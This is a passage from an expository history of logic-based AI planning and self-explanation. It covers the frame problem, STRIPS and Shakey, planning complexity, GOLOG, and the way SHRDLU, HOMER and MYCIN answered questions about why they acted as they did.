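Suppose that the room with the box has an open door, and that the robot must leave through it after pushing the box. The knowledge base contains open(door, S1). QA3 cannot prove that the door is still open after the push, because no axiom excludes the possibility that pushing boxes closes doors. Somebody has to add:

```
∀s (  open(door, s) →  open(door, push(b, c, s)) )
∀s ( ¬open(door, s) → ¬open(door, push(b, c, s)) )
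```

That makes two axioms for one action and one fact. With 10 actions and 50 changeable facts, a complete description may need up to 2 × 10 × 50 = 1,000 axioms about what does not change (slightly fewer in practice, since every action changes something). McCarthy and Hayes named this the *frame problem*. While trying to prove that a man could telephone someone, they found they could not show that he still had a telephone after looking up the number. Their own count was mn conditions for n actions and m fluents, which is 500 here. The count above is twice that because it treats "stays true" and "stays false" separately.

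Writing the axioms is only part of the work, because the prover must also use them. If a door starts open and the last step of a ten-step plan needs it open, the prover has to show that each of the first nine steps leaves it open. It has to do the same for every other fact the plan relies on. Green reported that with many such facts the prover "will take a long time to find the solution".

### One axiom for each fact

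A much shorter way of writing all this came two decades later. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, proposed collecting everything that can change a fact into a single *successor-state axiom*. For doors it might read:

```
open(x, result(a, s))  ↔  a = open-door(x)  ∨  ( open(x, s) ∧ a ≠ close-door(x) )
```

A door is open after action a if and only if either a opened it, or it was already open and a did not close it. Pushing a box neither opens nor closes a door, so the door stays as it was. The 50 facts now need 50 axioms instead of up to 1,000. The program also needs an axiom for each of the ten actions, stating when that action is possible, and statements that actions with different names are different actions. Without those statements, it could not rule out that pushing the box and closing the door are the same action.

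This economy depends on the "if and only if", so whoever writes the axiom must list every action that can open or close a door. If the axiom omits draughts and one slams the door shut, the agent will still prove that the door is open. The axioms must also cover indirect effects, such as a cup moving with the drawer it sits in, and no action may make the same fact both true and false. In his subtitle, Reiter calls this "A simple solution (sometimes)". Brachman and Levesque (2005) note further limits in teaching slides. The basic situation calculus does not represent how long actions take, unknown events, simultaneous actions, continuous movement, or actions made up of other actions.

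Successor-state axioms also don't remove the work of carrying facts forward. To find out whether the door is open after ten actions, a program can apply the axiom backwards, turning a question about the last situation into one about the situation before it, until it reaches the start. That still takes a step for every action. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, calls this the inferential frame problem and distinguishes it from the representational one, which he says successor-state axioms solve. Researchers had developed another formalism, the *fluent calculus*, about ten years earlier, mainly to solve the inferential problem.

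Another difficulty, the *qualification problem*, is stating every condition an action needs in order to work. McCarthy and Hayes had a rule that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation, but they then thought of exceptions: the page may be missing, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, or the person at the other end may suddenly have fallen ill. One can add a condition for each exception and still think of more. They suggested letting the program conclude that an action would "normally" succeed unless it had information about something that would prevent success, but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

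The hospital robot has the same problem. Its description of go(x, y) requires the robot to be at x with enough charge, but leaves out wet floors, locked wheels and a bed parked across the corridor, so its explanation of why the plan should work leaves them out too.

### SRI changes its method

From 1966 to 1972, SRI built and programmed Shakey, a wheeled cart about as tall as a person, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. It had no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. Green's program, QA3, was the problem solver in the first complete version, which SRI finished in 1969.

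One of Green's axioms for the robot handled the frame problem by stating that when the robot pushes an object, every other object stays where it is. This single axiom covers all the objects in the building, but Green pointed out that it is false whenever the pushed object bumps into something and moves it. The pushes were also inexact, because the robot had no grip on the object and the floor was uneven. Green proposed that the robot should push, back away, look at where the object ended up, and plan again from there.

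Another of Green's examples shows the trade-off in reasoning from first principles. A robot has to get onto a platform to push a box, and a ramp stands nearby. A programmer could give the robot an axiom that climbing a ramp from its bottom edge takes the robot to the top if the ramp's top edge is against the platform. Or the programmer could supply a more basic axiom, that any solid rectangular surface is a path if it is wide enough, not too steep and clear of obstacles. With the basic axiom, the robot might recognise that it could use a ramp lying on its side, or it might build a ramp. It would also be slower, and Green saw a danger that the prover would work out a good part of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem.

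SRI gave up planning by pure proof soon afterwards. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970) listed two major disadvantages of the approach. The first was the frame problem: the program had to re-establish every unchanged and irrelevant property of the world after each action. The second was that the program's efficiency was very sensitive to how people had encoded the problem, as with the Tower of Hanoi.

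The replacement was STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described as a program that searches through "world models" for one in which the goal is achieved. A world model is a list of logical sentences about a single moment. Each action has a precondition, a list of sentences to delete and a list of sentences to add. To predict the result of an action, STRIPS copies the world model, makes these deletions and additions, and leaves every other sentence unchanged. The program still uses QA3, but only to work out what follows within a single world model.

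Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of SRI's reports, gives an example. The robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, door D1 connects the two, and the goal is to have a box in R1. Two of its actions, in simplified form, are:

```
GOTHRU(d, r1, r2)          drive through door d from r1 to r2
  needs:    robot in r1, d connects r1 and r2
  deletes:  robot's old location
  adds:     robot in r2

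PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2)     push b through door d from r1 to r2
  needs:    b in r1, robot in r1, d connects r1 and r2
  deletes:  old locations of the robot and b
  adds:     robot in r2, b in r2
```

STRIPS tries to prove that there is a box in R1, and fails. It then looks for an action that would add what the proof lacks, and finds pushing the box into R1. This action requires the robot to be in R2 with the box, which is not true yet, so that becomes a subgoal. The robot can achieve it immediately by driving through D1. STRIPS therefore applies GOTHRU to the list of sentences, finds that the push is now possible, applies that, and proves the goal. The plan is to drive to R2 and push the box back through the door.

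STRIPS gained speed by handling part of its reasoning outside logic. Green's system would prove that the box stays in R2 while the robot drives there. STRIPS gets the same result from the way it copies its list, and no sentence in the knowledge base accounts for it. A STRIPS program that consulted only its stored sentences therefore couldn't explain why the robot expected the box to still be in R2.

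SRI did store the purposes of steps. After STRIPS made a plan, the system arranged it in a triangular table that recorded which effects of earlier actions survived to each later point, and marked the ones that a later action needed. The marked entries do the same job as the causal links in the hospital robot's plan. SRI's researchers wanted them for reusing plans and checking progress. In one of their examples, the system has a stored plan for closing a door and turning off a light. Given the task of turning off a light, it would extract only the steps required for that. If those steps also left the robot facing a certain way, and nothing depended on it, the program carrying out the plan would ignore the direction.

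### What Shakey did

Shakey drove between rooms, found routes around obstacles, and pushed boxes. The second version of the system, completed in 1971, worked in several rooms with connecting hallways. The rooms were real, but SRI had adapted them to the camera. The objects were large boxes and wedges with flat faces, which the researchers painted red, grey or white. They had first used black for contrast, but it reflected too little light back to the range-finder. The walls and floor were light, and the floor tiles were meant to have no visible markings. A dark strip ran along the bottom of each wall so that the robot could find the edge of the floor.

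The reports describe the robot as moving "very slowly". The control software therefore let a user give further orders during a movement, and made the user wait only for information that the movement might change. Taking a picture was also slow, because the robot kept its camera equipment switched off to save the batteries and needed about ten seconds to get it ready.

Most of the failures that Nilsson's collection describes concern seeing and moving. The robot lost track of its exact position as it drove, and corrected it by photographing known doorways and corners, with an angular error of about five degrees. A program that looked for obstacles by searching for changes in brightness picked up the texture of the supposedly plain floor tiles at steep camera angles. The researchers could filter that out, but shadows and reflections still caused false alarms. Sometimes the robot ran into things,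 and its touch sensors stopped it while a vision program tried to work out what it had hit. The researchers concluded that they had taken a very small first step towards general vision.

STRIPS planned with a fixed set of routines, such as "push" and "go to", which programmers had written by hand with error correction built in. Shakey therefore planned from first principles only down to the level of these routines. Programmers also had to decide which facts each routine should update. Many stored statements depended on others. For example, "the robot is next to the box" depended on the robot's position, so it could become false when the robot moved. SRI stored such statements with the basic facts they depended on, and deleted a statement if any of its facts was removed. This handled some indirect effects, provided somebody had recorded the dependence.

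Shakey influenced work well beyond robotics. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) credit the project with prompting both STRIPS and A*, a shortest-path method that programmers still use widely.

### How hard planning is

STRIPS got rid of the frame axioms, but it still had to search for a plan. With 50 facts that can each be true or false, there are 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about a million billion, and even the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. In the Tower of Hanoi, a mild example, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is seven for three discs and more than a billion for thirty.

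Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete* when the facts contain no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them, and most researchers believe that none exists.

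*Complexity, Decidability and Undecidability Results for Domain-Independent Planning* (Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian, 1995) studies planning problems whose descriptions contain variables. If the language has function symbols, which let a few sentences refer to infinitely many objects, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Without function symbols the question is decidable, but the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the description. If the actions are fixed in advance and only the starting state and the goal vary, the problem is again in PSPACE.

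These theorems rule out a general planner that is always right and always fast, though for the problems in PSPACE this depends on the assumption that most researchers make. The limits come from the problem, not from the use of logic, so they would also apply to a neural network that had to answer the same question in every case. But the theorems describe the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. If roads run both ways and a van can carry anything, one can deliver a hundred parcels by taking them one at a time, even though finding the shortest route may be very hard. Bylander also identified easier classes of problem. For example, a program can quickly decide whether a plan exists if actions never make anything false and never require anything to be false.

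### GOLOG and the museum guide

Another way to make the search manageable is to have a person do part of the planning. Hector Levesque, Raymond Reiter and colleagues (1997) introduced GOLOG, a programming language that they built on the situation calculus and successor-state axioms. A GOLOG program is a sketch of what the agent should do, with some choices left open. For a robot that shows visitors around a museum, it might look like this:

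```
while some exhibit is requested:
    pick an exhibit e such that requested(e)
    go-to(e)
    explain(e)
go-to(entrance)
```

The "pick" line leaves open which exhibit comes next. The GOLOG interpreter looks for a proof that there is a situation in which the whole program, started now, has finished, and it reads the sequence of actions off that proof. This adds a program to Green's question, which makes the search much smaller because the interpreter considers only sequences that fit the program. GOLOG also allows actions made up of other actions, one of the features that Brachman and Levesque found missing from the basic situation calculus. It falls between planning from first principles and using a plan library, because the programmer chooses how much to leave open.

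In May 1997 a GOLOG program helped to control RHINO, a robot that guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (Wolfram Burgard, Armin Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reported that the robot ran for 47 hours over six days, travelled 18.6 kilometres and met 99.75% of the requests it received. It had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage.

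RHINO used logical proof only in its top layer, which worked out a sequence of actions such as going to an exhibit and presenting it. Another program turned each action into commands for the lower layers and monitored their progress. In those layers, RHINO estimated its position by calculating probabilities from its sensor readings, and separate programs planned its path and kept it from hitting people. The success figure therefore mainly shows that the robot could find its way through a crowd, which was the hard part. Ordering a few exhibits is not a severe test of planning. RHINO's talks to visitors were about the exhibits, not its own objectives.

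### The planners of 2025 and 2026

Planning programs in use today owe more to STRIPS than to QA3. Most of them read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which researchers created in 1998 so that their programs could compete on the same tasks. PDDL describes actions mainly by their preconditions and effects, as STRIPS did, and the hospital robot's action descriptions could be written in it with little change. A typical planner starts from the current state and tries actions, guided by a heuristic. Many heuristics come from solving a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false, which is one of Bylander's easy cases. Extensions of PDDL cover durations and continuous change, which the basic situation calculus left out. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, from 2026, concerns planners that handle these features. Other researchers ask language models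 to write the plan or the PDDL description.

Logic also returned to planning in a different form. In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman showed that a program can fix the number of steps in a plan and translate the planning problem into one large formula of propositional logic. For Green's box, the program would first test for a one-step plan and find that the formula cannot be true. It would then test for a two-step plan and find a way to make the formula true, in which the robot pushes the box to c and then to d. Gelfond and Kahl's textbook agents plan in a similar way. Because the number of steps is fixed, the search always ends, which Green could not guarantee. But the plan comes from a list of which statements are true at each step, and unlike Green's proof, this list does not record the purpose of any step. A program has to work out the purposes afterwards by matching what each step requires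 with what earlier steps supplied.

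## SHRDLU and HOMER: programs that answered "why did you do that?"

SRI recorded the purposes of Shakey's steps so that it could reuse plans and check their progress. During the same years, Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a similar record to answer people's questions. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes his program SHRDLU, which controlled a simulated hand over a table of toy blocks. A person typed orders and questions in English, and SHRDLU moved the blocks on a screen and typed its replies, taking 5 to 20 seconds per sentence.

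SHRDLU stored the facts of the scene as statements close to logic, for example that one object was a block and that it supported another. Its knowledge of how to act took a different form. Winograd wrote it in PLANNER, a language in which each method is a short program marked with the goal it achieves. Three of the methods, put into English and simplified, are:

```
to grasp X:
    get rid of anything already in the hand
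    clear the top of X
    move the hand to X and take hold of it

to clear the top of X:
    get rid of each thing that rests on X

to get rid of X:
    put X on the table, or if that fails, on something else
```

Each line sets a goal that may call another method. To get rid of a pyramid, the program has to put it somewhere, which requires grasping it, so the program may call the method it started in again. It plans the whole sequence before the hand moves. If a choice leads to a dead end, PLANNER erases that part of the plan and tries something else. A person had written the methods, so SHRDLU relied on a plan library more than on first principles, though it worked out itself which objects were in the way and where to put them.

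### Climbing the record

In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user asks SHRDLU to stack up both of the red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. It puts a green cube on the large red block, takes a green pyramid off the small red cube, and puts the red cube on top of the stack.

When the program finished one of its more important methods, it stored an event: the goal, the times at which it started and ended, and a *reason*. The reason was the nearest goal above it that the program was also recording. If the goal came straight from the user's sentence, the reason was a special symbol that meant "because you asked me to". With invented labels, the part of the record that concerns the pyramid looks roughly like this:

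```
      event                                      reason
E1    stack up the two red blocks and a cube     the user's request
E2    put the red cube on the green cube         E1
E3    clean off the red cube                     E2
E4    get rid of the green pyramid               E3
E5    put the green pyramid somewhere else       E4
```

Later the user asks when the program picked up the pyramid. SHRDLU recorded picking something up only if the user had ordered it, but a rule allowed it to infer the action from the fact that it had put the object somewhere (E5). It replies that it picked up the pyramid while it was stacking up the blocks. The user asks why, and the program answers "To get rid of it" (E4). The user then asks why four more times. The program answers that it got rid of the pyramid to clean off the red cube (E3), cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green cube (E2), and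 put it there to build the stack (E1). Its last answer is "Because you asked me to", and the record contains no higher goal.

To answer a "how" question, SHRDLU looks down the record. Asked how it built the stack, it lists the events directly below E1: it put a large red block on the table, a large green cube on that, and the red cube on top. It doesn't mention removing the pyramid, because that was part of a lower-level goal. If an action has no recorded steps below it, SHRDLU replies that it can't analyse how it did it.

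These answers were faithful but incomplete. When SHRDLU gave a goal as its reason for a step, that goal's method had led to the step, so the goal was a real cause rather than an explanation made up afterwards. The record also let the program reject questions with false premises. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it replied that it could not explain a non-existent event. But the record left out some steps. In Winograd's simplified listing, the program cleans off a cube to grasp it, and grasps it to put it somewhere. The reply skipped the grasping because the program had not recorded it.

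### What the record left out

The user's request allowed either a green cube or a pyramid on the stack. Winograd remarks that SHRDLU chose the green cube that had nothing on it, but its record of an event had no place for the alternatives or the reason for the choice. SHRDLU could answer a "why" question only with the next goal up, so it couldn't explain why it had used a cube rather than a pyramid. Its method for getting rid of things hides a similar preference, trying the table first only because Winograd wrote that line first. The hospital robot's preference for a short first corridor was hidden in its search code in the same way.

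Another drawback of writing knowledge as methods was that SHRDLU couldn't easily use it to answer some questions. Early in the dialogue, the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. The scene contains no example, and SHRDLU answers that it doesn't know. The user then orders it to stack up two pyramids, and it tries, fails and answers "I can't". Its methods ruled out such a stack, but as Winograd notes, it had no easy way to answer the question without examining those methods. SHRDLU could have used a stored sentence saying that nothing can rest on a pyramid both to plan and to answer the question. McCarthy had claimed this advantage for sentences over program code.

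SHRDLU could use some sentences in the way McCarthy hoped. When the user told it that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, then ordered one, the program built it from the definition alone. Other sentences did not affect what it did. For example, it had a rule from which it could prove that the robot liked everything, but the methods Winograd sets out for moving blocks never use that rule. A statement that the robot liked the box would therefore not have explained why it did anything with the box.

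Winograd wanted SHRDLU to say more about itself. If a user asked how it built stacks in general, he thought, it should read its own methods and turn them into English. PLANNER's goals and subgoals seemed to him ideal for this, but he had not written such a program. Two years later, Winograd (1973) described SHRDLU as able to answer questions about its reasoning "to a limited extent". In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he recalled working through the published dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably handle a question close to one in the dialogue, but nobody had tried to make it robust enough for a stranger to use. The dialogue shows that a program can answer a series of "why" questions from a record of its goals, but it doesn't show how often SHRDLU would have answered an ordinary user's questions.

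### A submarine with a calendar

SHRDLU had complete information about its scene, and nothing moved unless SHRDLU moved it. *A basic agent* (Vere and Bickmore, 1990) describes HOMER, a program with neither advantage, built at Lockheed's artificial intelligence centre in Palo Alto. HOMER controlled a simulated submarine in a flat "Seaworld" of logs, mines, ships, an island and a pier. It started with the locations of the fixed objects and very little information about the rest. The experimenters could use a mouse to move objects while HOMER wasn't observing them.

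HOMER had a planner that reasoned about time, and another program that carried out each action at the scheduled time. Simulated perception ran about every two seconds and covered a sector 120 degrees wide and 150 feet deep. It supplied the type, position and size of every visible object without error, so HOMER avoided the vision problems that had caused many of Shakey's failures. A memory of events recorded what the submarine had done and seen and what people had said to it. Other programs interpreted and produced English, and HOMER could use about 800 of a planned 1,900 words. The whole system was about 63,000 lines of Lisp, a programming language, including rules and facts, and Vere and Bickmore had run about 100 scenarios successfully.

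Programs called *reflective processes* monitored HOMER's memory for patterns that showed what had happened, but they didn't examine the reasons for it. For example, HOMER "reached" an object if its new position was at the object and its old one was not, and it "returned" if it had also been there before. When one of these programs found its pattern, HOMER reported the event ("I've left the island again"), whether or not it would interest anyone.

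The planner worked from first principles. Each action had conditions and effects, as in STRIPS, with estimates of the time and fuel it would take. Vere and Bickmore defined English verbs in similar terms. For example, "give" requires that the giver has the object, and its effect is that the recipient has it and the giver does not. They complained that researchers who translated English into logic usually stopped too early. Translating "a man painted a hollow tube" with a predicate paint(x, y) doesn't specify what painting requires or changes. Someone has to write axioms for that, and they said nobody had taken the trouble to do so for common English verbs. Their own definitions let HOMER turn an order into a goal for its planner.

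### One planner, two jobs

HOMER treated a question as a kind of command in which the speaker's goal is to learn something. It extracted that goal and sent it to the same planner that handled orders, but switched the planner to *inference mode*, in which it could use rules of inference but not real actions.

Suppose someone asks whether the package is at the barge. In its ordinary mode, the planner would treat "the package is at the barge" as a goal and might plan to carry the package there. In inference mode, it can only try to derive the statement from what HOMER has stored. Under one stored rule, for example, a thing is "at" an object if the distance between them is no more than the thing's longest dimension, so a six-foot person within six feet of a door is at the door. If the planner succeeds, it produces a "plan" made up entirely of inferences, and HOMER uses this to answer the question.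 Vere and Bickmore's planner was proving theorems, the reverse of Green's earlier use of a theorem prover to produce plans.

In one scenario, Tim orders HOMER to drop the package at the barge next Saturday at 9 p.m. The package is on the end of the pier. HOMER says OK, forms a plan and does nothing yet, because it is too early. In outline, the plan is:

```
go to the package    so that HOMER can pick it up
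pick it up           at 8:56 p.m., so that it travels with HOMER
go to the barge      so that HOMER can drop it there
drop it              at 9:00 p.m., which achieves the goal
```

Tim asks whether HOMER will be at the pier next Saturday, and it says yes. When he asks why, HOMER answers, "I'll go to the pier in order to pick up the package." It then says that it will pick up the package at 8:56 p.m. and that the package will be at the barge on Sunday. Tim's order mentioned neither the pier nor picking anything up. HOMER had found both steps while planning, and it could give the pick-up as its reason for going to the pier. Unlike SHRDLU's answers in its dialogue, which explained what it had already done, HOMER's answer explained a trip that it had not yet begun.

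Next the experimenters move the barge and tell HOMER roughly where it is now. HOMER replies "Oh" and makes a new plan. Its planner kept track of the facts that later steps depended on, much as the causal links do in the hospital robot's plan. When new information contradicted one of these facts, the planner turned the steps that depended on it back into goals and planned again. HOMER answered from its current plan, so its stated intentions could still match the plan when the world changed.

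Vere and Bickmore answered critics who doubted that an autonomous vehicle needs English. People worry about such vehicles "running amok", they replied, and would want to question one before, during and after a trip to find out what had happened and why.

### "Sorry"

In another scenario, Steve sends HOMER to the island and tells it not to leave today. Tim then takes over the conversation and asks for a picture of the Codfish, another vessel in the Seaworld. HOMER says "OK" and then, after a delay, "Sorry". It cannot form a plan because it would have to leave the island to photograph the Codfish. The next day Tim repeats his request, and HOMER carries it out.

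Vere and Bickmore say that HOMER offered no excuses when it could not form a plan, so Tim can't tell whether the camera is broken, the Codfish is lost or somebody has given a conflicting order. HOMER gave the same reply, "Sorry", for a quite different reason when it was told to lose a log. Losing something means not knowing where it is. HOMER could drop the log and swim away, but it would still believe the log was where it had left it.

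HOMER did briefly store information about such failures. The planner had a memory, separate from the memory of events, in which it recorded each goal it expanded, each pair of actions it put in order and each constraint that an attempted plan violated. It used these notes to decide which choices to undo. But the language programs had no access to them, so nobody could ask, for example, when HOMER had decided to refuel. The planner also erased its notes each time it started again, and HOMER used the planner to answer questions. If inference mode erased them too, as seems likely, asking why the plan had failed would have erased the notes needed for the answer, even if the language programs had been able to read them.

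The planner could explain a successful plan from the plan itself, but a failed search produces no plan. To answer Tim, HOMER would have needed to keep the notes and pick out the one constraint that mattered, Steve's order. Picking it out takes further work, because a planner may record many violations before the search fails.

### Believing whatever it was told

SHRDLU checked statements about where things were against its complete knowledge of the scene. When told there had been five blocks to the left of the box at a certain time, it replied that there had been only four. HOMER's knowledge was incomplete, and it accepted everything people told it, even if this contradicted what it already believed.

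Perception could then overrule what HOMER had heard, but only for things in view. If HOMER was looking at Tim somewhere else and someone said that Tim was at the barge, it moved him to the barge in its records. About two seconds later it saw him in his original place. It recorded that Tim had been at the barge for a moment and had come back, rather than concluding that the speaker was wrong. It did not detect that he could not have moved so fast. In another case, HOMER turned away from the dry dock and Steve gave it coordinates for a boat. A few seconds later it announced that the boat had entered the dry dock again, although Steve might have been lying. Like the wheelchair-mounted arm that accepts its user's corrections, HOMER could therefore explain itself faithfully and still be wrong about the world.

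### Difficulties of size

Vere and Bickmore expected specialists to object that each part of HOMER was weaker than the best program of its kind. They answered that an integrated agent should be judged like a decathlete, on all the events together. To those who wanted a real vehicle, they replied that pilots and physicists use simulations too, and that theirs let them work on planning and language without having to solve perception. This is a reasonable defence for a study of whether a program can state the purpose of its plans. But because HOMER ran in a simulation, it never had to explain an action that rested on a blurred picture or an uncertain position.

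They also expected people to think of situations that HOMER's rules did not cover, such as an ichthyosaur ramming the submarine. They chose to cover 99% of cases and ignore the rest, arguing that people also work with approximate knowledge and make mistakes. In effect, they handled the qualification problem by not listing the rare exceptions. This was easier in the Seaworld than it would be at sea, because the only thing there besides HOMER that moved by itself was one ship on patrol.

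HOMER's developers reported limits that are more damaging than these objections. The system was fragile, and adding one feature would stop another from working in certain cases. Less than half of the planned vocabulary was in place, and many common verbs, such as "keep", "prevent" and "allow", each seemed almost to need a separate theory. Planning took from ten seconds to several minutes, and answering a question took from a few seconds to a few minutes. HOMER relied on its memory of past experiences to account for itself, but questions about its past took longer to answer as that memory grew, so the experimenters usually kept its lifespan short. They thought that a better retrieval program would help.

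Vere and Bickmore called SHRDLU the closest earlier approximation to HOMER, and quoted another researcher who described it as "nonportable and nonextensible". They had extended HOMER well beyond SHRDLU, but progress had slowed.

### The goal at the top

Both programs could answer two of the five questions a person can ask an agent about its aims: what it had done and what a step was for. HOMER could also say what it intended to do. Neither program could explain why it had chosen one option over another. They also couldn't check whether the goal they named had really determined their choice, because neither SHRDLU's methods nor the notes of HOMER's planner could be queried.

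When asked why it had a goal at all, SHRDLU could report only that the user had asked. HOMER, by contrast, could store a sentence stating that a certain person had a certain goal, and its memory recorded each order and who gave it. It tried to achieve people's goals whenever it knew about them. When Steve remarked that Tim wanted the log that HOMER had lost the day before, HOMER treated this as an order, fetched the log and dropped it at Tim's feet. In the published scenarios, nobody asks HOMER where a goal came from, but it had stored the facts needed to answer.

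HOMER made little use of those facts in deciding what to do. Nobody could cancel a command, including the person who had given it. HOMER also didn't weigh one person's wishes against another's. Tim's request for a picture failed because the planner had to satisfy both it and Steve's order to stay on the island, and could not. HOMER had no sentence ranking Steve's order above Tim's request.

The nearest thing to a value in HOMER was a restriction on shooting. Vere and Bickmore gave the submarine the ability to shoot so that they could stage scenarios about Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. HOMER would shoot a mine or a shark, but not a person. It gave no reasons when it could not form a plan, so someone who ordered it to shoot a person would presumably have received the same "Sorry" that Tim did when he asked for a photograph.

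## MYCIN: from listing rules to giving reasons

SHRDLU and HOMER could explain what a step was for, but nobody had to rely on their explanations. MYCIN, by contrast, advised doctors. A group at Stanford University began developing it in 1972 to identify the bacteria causing a serious infection, often before laboratory results were available, and to recommend antibiotics. Doctors are responsible for the drugs they prescribe, so the developers wanted them to be able to question the program. MYCIN was probably the first system whose explanations researchers studied closely, and they learned most from the questions it couldn't answer.

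MYCIN did not use full first-order logic. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules with conditions of a restricted form, and its only inference was the step from "if A then B" and A to B. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers rank such systems below theorem provers in deductive power. Each rule also had a *certainty factor*, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If certainty factors were pure probabilities, a positive one would be roughly

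```
( P(h|e) − P(h) ) / ( 1 − P(h) )
```

which is the share of the remaining doubt about hypothesis h that evidence e removes. Evidence that raises the probability of h from 0.2 to 0.6 removes half the doubt, so its factor is 0.5. In practice the factors also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an infection untreated.

MYCIN is still good evidence about logic-based agents because it stored its knowledge as separate statements that a person could read, and reached conclusions by chaining them together. If an explanation fails because the statements leave something out, rewriting them in a richer logic will not add the missing information.

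### Asking WHY and HOW

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show how a doctor could question MYCIN during a consultation. One of the rules in their example, put into plainer English, is:

```
RULE 037
if    the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test)
and   it is rod-shaped
and   it can grow with or without oxygen
and   the patient did not catch the infection in hospital
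then  it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria   (0.8)
```

MYCIN works backwards from its goals. To identify the organism, it tries Rule 003, which requires the organism's family. Finding the family becomes a subgoal, so MYCIN tries Rule 037. It has already established the rule's first three conditions, but only the doctor can say whether the fourth holds, so it asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

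If the doctor types WHY, the program looks up the rule that led to the question. It replies that the doctor's answer will help determine the organism's family, lists the three conditions it has established, and prints the rest of the rule. A second WHY moves up one level, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism.

A HOW question moves down the chain of reasoning. If the user asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 027, which supported that conclusion with a certainty of 0.8 and growth only without oxygen with a certainty of 0.2. If the user asks how it got the result of the staining test, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user answered.

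MYCIN took these answers from a *history tree*, which recorded each goal, the rules it tried for that goal and whether each rule succeeded. SHRDLU kept a similar record of its goals, but MYCIN also recorded which condition had made a rule fail. A doctor could ask afterwards whether it had considered steroids. The answer would give the rule that would have used them and explain that the program's records already showed the patient was not taking any. For conclusions it had never considered, MYCIN searched for relevant rules and worked out what had blocked them. It could therefore answer some "why not" questions, unlike SHRDLU and HOMER.

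The commands grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work, the first version printed the current rule in the programming language Lisp, and the developers then had the program translate it into English. Randall Davis added WHY, HOW and the history tree as the start of TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which was meant to let a medical expert correct the rules without a programmer's help. An expert who disagreed with MYCIN's conclusion about a patient could use the explanation to find the rule at fault and change it.

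TEIRESIAS also produced *rule models*, which summarise what the rules in a group have in common. If a user asked how MYCIN decides that an organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it could use a rule model to answer that the relevant rules generally mention the site of the culture, the staining test and the organism's shape, and that the last two tend to appear together. This answer describes a pattern in the rules but gives no reason for it.

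### A blind test against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions with those of doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a specialist in training, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

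| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34–50 | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Specialist in training | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

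MYCIN came first on individual ratings, but was only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. The treating doctors matched it on the number of cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, often by prescribing several drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, although one or none would have been enough in six of them. The evaluators also disagreed among themselves. In one case, four prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's advice.

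The study covered only ten cases, so it supports saying that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for this disease, but not that it prescribed better. It did not test MYCIN's explanations, because the evaluators saw only the prescriptions. Examiners did later grade the explanations given by chemistry programs in Project Halo.

Doctors never used MYCIN on the wards. Its developers had meant to try it there, but they stopped work on its knowledge of infections in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. For each consultation, doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about results that other computers in the same building already held. They could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. They would rather telephone a specialist. Yu and colleagues added that questions of cost and law remained open.

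MYCIN also lacked knowledge that any doctor would take for granted. John McCarthy, who had proposed the advice taker, once mischievously told it that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and MYCIN accepted this.

### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975. By April he had written an essay, which he recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), on why one very simple rule was so difficult to understand. The problem became serious when he built GUIDON, a program that was supposed to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) the rule reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." A student who asks for the reason needs something like this:

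```
a young child takes tetracycline
   → the drug settles in the growing bones
   → the child's permanent teeth turn dark
   → this is an undesirable change to the body
   → do not give the drug
```

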